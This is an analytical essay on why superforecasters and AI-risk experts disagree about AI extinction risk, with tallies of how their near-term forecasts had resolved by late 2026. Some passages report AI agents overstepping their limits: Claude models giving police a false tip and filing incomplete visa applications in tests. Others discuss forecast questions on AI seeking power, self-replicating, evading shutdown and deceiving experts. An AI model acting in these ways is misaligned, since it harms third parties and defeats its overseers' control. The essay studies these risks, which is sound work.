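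Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, gave fairly similar chances of 15% growth, at 35% and 52% respectively. Vincent's estimate of the risk would rise to 60% if the growth happened and fall to about 14% if it didn't, because he thought economically useful AI and world-ending AI would have a lot in common. Stella's would fall to 1% if it happened and rise to about 20% if it didn't, because she noticed that the rules didn't count anything produced by AI outside human control. Growth of 15% would therefore mean that people had already learned to control very powerful systems, and a later catastrophe would require those methods to fail on later systems.

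Some of the split may therefore come from how closely people read the rules. Xander, another concerned participant, gave a simpler reason for becoming less worried: humanity would have survived a year with such powerful AI.

Among the skeptics, the question affected Ash's and Dean's risk estimates most. Ash's would have risen from 0.1% to 0.5%, and Dean's would have fallen from 1% to 0.7%. Flint saw no connection between growth and extinction risk, since he expected any extinction to come from AI with the wrong goals, however fast the economy grew. If the growth did happen, Dean and Stella would nearly agree about the risk, while Vincent would be much further from both. The groups' very different growth forecasts therefore do little to explain their different risk estimates.

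### Multiplying the steps

Teshi, a concerned participant, thought the two sides started from different assumptions when they calculated the risk. Skeptics tended to list the events that would have to occur for humanity to die out, estimate the chance of each, and multiply those chances together. Teshi called this "default-success", because humanity survives unless everything on the list goes wrong. Concerned participants tended to list what would have to go right for humanity to survive, which Teshi called "default-failure". Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the other side was about the long chain of steps to extinction.

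The assumption matters because multiplication quickly produces small numbers:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

If extinction requires five steps with an 80% chance each, the risk of extinction is 33%. The risk is 67% if survival requires five such steps, because survival then has a 33% chance.

Moderate differences at each step can also produce a large difference in the final estimate. If there were five equally likely steps, each would need a probability of about 26% to give the skeptics' final median of 0.12%, or about 72% to give the concerned group's 20%. Two people could disagree by that much on every step without either seeming unreasonable, yet their final estimates would differ by a factor of about 170.

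Something similar happened with the steps in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 above 10%. The skeptic who worked through his questions during the follow-up arrived at about 0.002%, at least 5,000 times lower, though the two may have defined catastrophe slightly differently.

#### Steps that depend on one another

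Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People often forget this and estimate each step as if they knew nothing about the others.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI developers are careless, in which case each of five steps toward extinction has a 90% chance of happening. If they are careful, each step has a 15% chance. The overall chance of any one step is 30%, and multiplying the five chances together gives 0.24%. But the steps tend to occur together because carelessness makes all of them more likely, so the true chance of all five is 11.8%, nearly 50 times higher.

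The same mistake makes survival look too unlikely. Suppose there is a 75% chance that people are competent. If they are, each of five safeguards works 98% of the time, and if they aren't, each works 26% of the time. Each safeguard then works 80% of the time on average. Multiplying that average across all five gives a 33% chance of survival, but the true chance is 68%. Ignoring the connections between steps therefore pushes the two sides' estimates further apart.

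#### Other routes

A calculation can also omit other ways of reaching the same outcome, so Carlsmith treats estimates from his steps as a lower bound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly objects to multiplying the same list of factors, such as an AI's capability, autonomy and access, for every route to disaster, because their importance depends on the route. It also counts outcomes without a sudden catastrophe, such as people gradually and permanently losing power.

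Omitted routes probably matter less than connected steps. Ten independent routes with a 0.24% chance each would total only 2.4%, and reaching 20% would take about 92.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which multiplies the probabilities of the steps to an earlier milestone, acknowledges both problems and says its framework nearly guarantees a low estimate. It responds that its steps are general enough to cover many routes and that its probabilities take the earlier steps into account. Readers can check the first claim by looking for a route that avoids one of the steps, but the second is harder to check because it depends on what the forecasters had in mind.

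The case for default-failure also omits the possibility that humanity gets lucky, as Wesley, a concerned participant, acknowledged in his call with Blake. Wesley thought survival depended mainly on solving two technical problems, supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors and detecting AI that only pretends to share their goals. But he gave humanity about a 50% chance of being fine even if nobody solved them. A calculation that treats solving them as necessary would therefore overstate the risk.

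#### Choosing the default

The probabilities of extinction and survival must add up to 100%, so the two methods should give the same answer if people apply them correctly. Working through both would be a useful check, because someone who gets a 33% chance of extinction from one list and a 33% chance of survival from the other has made a mistake. Yael, a concerned participant, apparently saw merit in both methods. She listed "extinction looks conjunctive" among the skeptics' best arguments and "non-extinction looks conjunctive" among the concerned group's.

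The choice of default can also come up again within a single step of an estimate. Gus, a skeptic, reasoned that a superintelligent AI could have any number of goals, and gave a 15% chance that it would seek human extinction. Gus's overall estimate was 0.5%, so the remaining steps had to multiply to about 3%. Riley, on the concerned side, thought nearly all goals would lead an AI to get rid of human civilization unless its designers hit the very narrow target of preserving it. Gus counted the goals that require human extinction, whereas Riley saw danger in nearly every goal that doesn't require human survival. Most conceivable goals probably require neither, so the answer depends on what an AI would do to people who were in its way.

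*Probing the Improbable* (2008) raises a further problem for very low estimates. When an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the true risk also includes the chance that the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. The paper applies this to fears that particle colliders might destroy the earth, and points out that experts had missed a significant flaw in the safety argument for an earlier collider. If a skeptic puts the risk at 0.12% but sees a 10% chance that their reasoning is unsound, their estimate is consistent only if the risk would be below 1.2% when the reasoning is unsound. The correction matters much less for high estimates, as does averaging over precedents.

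### Which claim is extraordinary

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was extraordinary to predict the extinction of humans, who had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent.

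The rule can't settle the dispute, because "extraordinary" means unlikely given what a person already believes. In the call with Wesley, Blake didn't think current safeguards looked sufficient and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley agreed with this but said he couldn't derive "one-in-a-thousand" from it. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to millions of possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake called that a fair description. Blake's low estimate therefore depended on the assumption that people survive in nearly all of those cases, which Wesley challenged.

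*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a die to show how much such assumptions matter. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. If you assume that the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen, the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls these figures the "belief" (1/6) and "plausibility" (4/6) of a star, and proposes that policymakers ask for both instead of relying on a single probability.

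An estimate of 25% could come from someone with strong evidence on both sides, or from someone who is 99.6% ignorant and has 0.1% of the possible evidence for catastrophe and 0.3% against it. Lohn suggests that imprecise language may explain some of the 250-fold gap between the groups.

His measures would have shown more clearly how little anyone knew, but they might not have reduced the disagreement. Two people can be equally ignorant and still give 0.1% and 25% if they extend the little evidence they have to everything they don't know. If they instead treat catastrophe and survival as equally likely wherever they lack evidence, both will end up near 50%. They still have to decide what to assume about the hidden faces, which is what Blake and Wesley were arguing about.

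### Theory and demonstrated harm

Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to treat them with "a high degree of skepticism", and doubted that the two sides would ever agree about instrumental convergence. Other skeptics also gave little weight to theories without real examples. Some concerned participants saw the appeal of this view. When FRI asked for the skeptics' best arguments, Pascal wrote that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability.

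Wesley didn't accept that the case for concern was long or complicated. He said that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, that they seem to be making progress, and that they don't know how to control what it will want. His version is much shorter than the skeptics' lists of steps, but it leaves out whether such a system would want to kill anyone, which the skeptics thought was one of the weakest steps.

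The two standards of evidence clashed when Wesley argued with Eve, a skeptic, about the paper-clip factory. Eve said that engineers use regularization, a technique that rewards smaller or simpler solutions, and that this rules out world-ending plans. Wesley cited a mathematical paper showing that many kinds of agents would tend to seek power, including agents whose rewards level off. Eve objected that the paper never mentioned regularization. Wesley answered that its results covered the kind she had described, even if it didn't use the term.

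Wesley was right that a general theorem can apply to a case it doesn't name. But a theorem about a tendency to seek power doesn't show how much power a real system would seek or whether it would kill people to get it. Dean, another skeptic, complained that a second paper Wesley had cited gave no evidence of actual behavior.

Demonstrated harm is a reasonable standard of evidence if a warning can come before the disaster. Gus and Kim would have accepted such a warning from evaluators, but Blake's estimate would barely have changed even after real physical harm.

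A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that nobody knew whether the concerned participants trusted long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI. Trusting them only about AI might be special pleading. Another reader thought that academic philosophy teaches people to be wary of long theoretical arguments, because many philosophical arguments convince almost nobody but their authors. The institute wants to test whether the same difference would appear in other debates, and whether trust in theoretical arguments is associated with higher or lower forecasting accuracy.

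### Later studies of why experts disagree

Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests that how people picture AI may matter more than their rules of reasoning. Field describes two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it won't have goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The skeptics' hope that AI would remain a tool fits the first cluster well.

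But the clusters are looser than their labels suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, so one may account for only about 6% of the variation in the other. 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, so the balance of opinion among AI experts in general may differ.

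In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied public statements instead. They used language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into individual premises. They then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the points where each pair of arguments first diverged.

Claims about cause and effect accounted for 40% of these points, forecasts for 26%, values for 11% and current facts for 19%, although current facts made up 39% of the premises. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, who also studies AI, answered that humanity gets no second chance after an extinction. Their disagreement is about whether past technologies are a suitable reference class for AI, although Koçak and colleagues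 class it as factual.

They also found that pessimistic conclusions rested on more premises, which seems to support the idea that the concerned side relies on longer arguments. But this held across all the AI topics they studied, and the difference was small, with an average of 5.9 premises for pessimists and 5.5 for optimists. Within a topic, the two sides used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causes and values. This is some evidence that optimists and pessimists don't reason in fundamentally different ways, though podcast guests may argue differently from people who have to write down a probability.

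Koçak and colleagues say FRI's follow-up also found that the disagreement was about causes and forecasts, not morals. That is a reasonable reading of the participants' comments, but FRI never measured their moral views.

### Did the precedents produce the estimates?

Thinking of Y2K and self-driving cars may have led the skeptics to give low estimates, or they may have chosen those examples because they already considered the risk low. FRI collected the first forecasts and the reasons for them together, so nobody can tell from the timing which came first.

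The precedents seem to have been only a small part of why most participants kept their estimates. If the estimates had come from the precedents, participants who changed their view of a precedent should also have changed their forecast. The only clear case was the concerned participant who looked again at the fate of other human species, and the effect was small. Pascal agreed with the skeptics about how hard it would be to kill everyone with current technology but still put the risk at 9%.

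A more general expectation about how fast the world changes might have produced both the precedents and the estimates. People who gave higher forecasts of transformative growth tended to give higher risk estimates, with a correlation of 0.72. But FRI had chosen two groups with opposite views, and any question that separates such groups will produce a high correlation, even if the answers are unrelated within each group.

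Personality differences may also help explain the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more readily, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. However, FRI gave no personality tests, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who may be used to working carefully on forecasting questions.

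An experiment could distinguish between these explanations better than further argument between the same 22 people. Researchers could recruit people with no settled view, assign them at random to study either failed predictions of disaster or the extinctions that followed the spread of humans, and then ask for forecasts. If the two groups gave similar answers, people probably find precedents afterwards to justify their views. If their answers differed widely, the first comparison a person hears could have a lasting influence on how dangerous they think AI is.

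## How the forecasts had fared by late 2026

Participants in both studies also forecast nearer-term events, and the outcomes of some were known by late 2026. Those outcomes provide a first check on the skeptics' expectation that the world changes slowly.

### The tournament's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. This count apparently treats each date within a question as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy scores. The most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. That difference could easily be due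 to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored at about the 3rd percentile.

The two groups tied overall, but not on every subject. Both underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters missed by more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
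| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold in 2035, and the median expert expected it to do so in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

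These results favor the experts' view of AI progress, but it's hard to say by how much. The Olympiad gold was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', and the other three results were between 2.2 and 3.5 times as likely. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to that for a single result than to the roughly 65 to 1 it would be if they were independent.

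Both groups expected too much change in climate technology. The superforecasters expected less than the experts did, so they came closer, although the same tendency made their AI forecasts less accurate. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

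FRI also compared participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

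Someone who assumed nothing would change would therefore have done at least as well as a typical participant across all 38 questions, despite being badly wrong about AI.

#### Accuracy and estimates of long-run risk

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI therefore could not use short-run accuracy, as it had hoped, to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust.

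This result does not establish that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of anyone's score, which pushes a correlation toward zero. The scores also cover topics other than AI, such as hydrogen prices and nuclear arsenals, so a person could have understood AI very well and still scored poorly overall.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent AI, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

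### Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025

Forecasters mostly didn't correct their expectations enough after the surprises of 2023 and 2024, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

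Some forecasts were wrong by a wide margin. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most forecasters, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

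Todd blames his errors on two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. On a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had tended to treat it as equivalent to going from 10% to 12%.

His scoring probably somewhat exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated progress. Before a deadline, a forecast can already have proved too low, but not too high. For example, Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but he couldn't count it as a miss in October. This bias can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath.

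Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, and there were none.

### The follow-up's questions about 2030

Participants in the follow-up answered 37 questions, all but one about events by roughly 2030. For the questions with the clearest news, the table shows where things stood in early December 2026 and each group's median forecast from spring 2023.

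| Event | Skeptics | Concerned | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplies the key steps in solving a famous open mathematical problem | 20% | 10% | Computer-checked AI proof published in September 2026 |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 65% | Needs a ruling |
| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | Needs a ruling |
| AI forecasts better than the median of ten superforecasters | 19% | 33% | Contest due in 2030; roughly level in 2026 |
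| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 10% | 80% | Open |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown (one hour) | 1% | 25% | Open |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | Open, but looks less likely |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | Survey due in 2030 |

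#### A famous problem solved

The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. AI would count as responsible for a solution if people had used it to identify the key pieces, which a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers was to judge. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

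Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. If the chance is the same every year, that corresponds to an 11% chance by the end of 2029, close to the concerned group's 10%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from a newer FRI survey, gives a median expert forecast of 60% that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd's own forecast was 7% by the end of 2027.

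On this question, the skeptics' 20% was therefore a better forecast of AI's capabilities than the concerned group's, and probably better than most AI researchers'.

The skeptics had also said that it wouldn't matter if AI solved such a problem. The question's median value of information among them was zero, even when Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated it with the concerned group's probabilities of the event. Strangely, the concerned participants' median estimate of the risk was 20% if AI succeeded and 23.8% if it didn't, so by their own 2023 estimates the news should have reassured them slightly.

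The skeptics declared their indifference to the result three years before the event, so it would be unfair to call it an excuse. But their indifference does mean that nobody can use the result to show they were wrong about extinction.

Other forecasters have changed their views because of AI's mathematical work. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) recalls arguing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He changed his mind once they could solve important open problems in mathematics. His new view was about what AI can do, and the skeptics might also have changed their minds about that without changing their estimates of the risk.

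#### Questions that need a ruling

The answer to the programming question depends on what counts as "reliably". METR, the organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, also measures how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes in May 2026, up from a record of an hour and a half in April. Most people wouldn't call an 80% success rate reliable, and a 10,000-line program would take an expert much longer than three hours. But models have kept improving since May, so the answer may already be yes, which both groups considered likely.

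The question about power-seeking has two conditions. First, an AI that cost at least $10 million must do one of several things without being told to, such as hacking, taking control of a bank account, manipulating people into acting for it, or getting around limits on its activities. Second, its developers must then try to disable or destroy it, either by choice or because a regulator makes them.

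AI agents have done things their developers didn't intend. According to a report in *The Verge* quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's news collection *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic found through tests and internal use that its Claude models had given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications through a government website. In response, Anthropic cut its internal tests off from the live internet.

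The false tip might count as manipulating people, but restricting a test isn't the same as disabling a model. But the question needs only one qualifying case, and a judge would have to decide whether pausing a model or removing its access is enough. The skeptics gave this event a 5% chance, so a lenient ruling that it had happened would surprise them much more than the mathematics result did.

Two other questions depend mostly on the judge. One requires four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence, and the other requires a model that has shown it can deceive human experts over a sustained period.

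#### AI against human forecasters

In 2030, an AI and a team of ten superforecasters are to answer the same 100 questions. Half will be about things with a long record of past data, such as the price of oil, and half about things without one, such as a close mayoral election in a small town. The AI wins if its Brier score is better than that of the team's median forecasts.

AI forecasting programs were already close to professional forecasters in 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals with a team of the ten best programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

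With more than three years of further progress to come, the skeptics' 19% now looks too low. So does the concerned group's 33%.

#### Testing and self-replication

In the follow-up, the groups' forecasts differed most on whether the US government would require testing of AI before deployment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the government took a related step on June 12, 2026, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension was an export control on models that Anthropic had already released, so it isn't a testing requirement.

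If the government still does not require testing by 2030, the skeptics will have been right about the event the two groups disagreed on most. But the median participant in each group said the outcome would have no bearing on the risk.

The question about self-replication matters more because both groups would have learned from it. To count, a model's plans for copying itself must be detailed and workable without direct human help, and the evidence must come from the real world or a close simulation. A model that can write a good plan but can't evade shutdown wouldn't count, so evaluators could report alarming results for years without settling the question.

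#### Changes of mind among experts

The concerned participants had said they would become much less worried if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. At least one of the five, Paul Christiano, has become more worried about the near term. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Nate Soares was still arguing for a very high risk at the Harvard event in March 2026. Unless Christiano or Soares halves his estimate, all three of the others would have to halve theirs. If fewer than three of the five do so, the concerned group's answers from 2023 imply a median risk of 32%, higher than at any point in the study.

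*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of other AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Such support falls well short of the pause described in the follow-up's question, which required enforced international agreements lasting at least six months.

The remaining questions are open. Several depend on a poll, a panel or an economic figure from around 2030, such as whether 15% of Americans will call AI the country's most important problem and whether US growth will average 4% a year. Others concern events that could happen at any time, such as a disaster caused by AI, a theoretical solution to alignment, or a war between major powers.

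An early tally of the questions is misleading because most can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens but "no" only at the deadline. The first results will therefore favor forecasters who expected more of the events to happen.

### What experts and superforecasters now expect

Since mid-2025 FRI has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for three years. These groups differ from those in the tournament, so changes between the two studies may partly reflect who took part. But LEAP can ask the same people a question twice.

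In its first survey, FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. It asked again in April and May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap fell by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more.

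The two groups also gave similar dates for AGI, which FRI defined as an affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years sooner than experts did.

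Predicting what a panel will agree on is different from predicting the outcome itself. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* found that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported an earlier question about what a panel would agree on, and the institute revised the report. Even so, the superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than the experts do.

Forecasters were still surprised. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability at the end of 2026 would take a person 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster said 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours for Mythos.

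#### New estimates of catastrophe

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is close to the tournament's definition. The table compares the panel's answers with the tournament's medians. It also includes four AI models' forecasts from FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

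| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | 2.13% | 9% |
| Tournament experts (2022) | 12% | 20% |
| LEAP experts (2026) | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | 15% |
| Four AI models (2026) | 12.3% | 19% |

The LEAP experts' 5% is less than half the figure from the tournament's AI experts, although AI improved enormously in between. The gap probably reflects who was surveyed rather than experts becoming less worried. Many of the tournament's experts had worked on existential risk or had links to effective altruism, while LEAP's panel is broader. The comparison therefore supports critics' suspicion that the tournament's experts were more worried than experts in general.

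The LEAP experts thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely if AI progressed quickly. Their median probability of one by 2100 was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. This fivefold difference is similar to the change among the tournament's superforecasters, whose median estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. It is much smaller than the roughly 170-fold gap between the follow-up's two groups.

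Superforecasters generally took the risk of harm from AI seriously. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert. Both groups most often expected such an event to involve cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. A person can think such harm is likely and still doubt that AI will kill hundreds of millions of people.

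The AI models' figure is close to that of the tournament's experts, but it's hard to interpret. In July 2026, FRI found that a model had matched superforecasters on FRI's own forecasting test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, but says researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill fades on unusual ones. The models share the superforecasters' problem of having earned their record on short-run questions. Their estimates for 2050 also ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and they learned from human writing that includes this debate.

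### Slow change after the benchmark misses

The skeptics' main precedents were about how slowly the world changes, and forecasters who expected slow change did badly on AI. One could conclude that those precedents are useless for judging the risk of extinction.

The case for this is fairly strong when it comes to dates. The errors were large and nearly all in the same direction, and they continued after forecasters had been warned. Some skeptics, such as James, gave low forecasts partly because they expected dangerous AI to arrive well after 2100. The further AI is ahead of the forecast dates, the weaker that argument becomes, because there is more time for something to go wrong before 2100.

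The skeptics' own forecasts give a rough idea of how much this should matter. Their median date for AI taking charge was 2450, which implies about a 12% chance by 2100 if the annual chance is constant. If all of their 0.12% risk came from cases where AI took charge by 2100, and the misses persuaded them that this was certain to happen, their risk estimate would rise about eightfold, to 1%. That would close about 40% of the final gap with the concerned group's 20% estimate when measured in log odds, or about 4% when measured in percentage points.

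That calculation is generous to the concerned side because no benchmark shows that AI will be in charge by 2100. But it may also be unfair to them, because it leaves unchanged the skeptics' belief that even an AI in charge would probably not destroy humanity. That belief depended partly on slow change. Some skeptics expected people to notice problems and respond, or to merge gradually with AI. In the LEAP survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by giving governments and society less time to adapt. A skeptic who accepted this would have to give an estimate above 1%, though the results don't show how far above.

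The skeptics' forecasts have fared better outside the laboratories. AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 without having a large effect on GDP or employment. One study, reported by *Ars Technica* and also quoted by AI Forecast Ledger, found that AI coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. The skeptics predicted this kind of delay, though a single dangerous system might not need to spread to cause harm.

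The no-change rule's good performance across the tournament's 38 questions also shows that slow change is a sensible default in most subjects, but forecasters still have to recognize the exceptions. The rule works for hydrogen and nuclear arsenals but fails for AI, so its good overall average doesn't make it a good guide to AI.

None of the resolved questions concerned whether an AI would want to kill people or whether it could reach the last survivors in Papua New Guinea, so the misses provide the least evidence on these points. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not support the skeptics on them either, because someone who put the risk at 20% by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would have given humanity a 99% chance of avoiding one between spring 2023 and late 2026.
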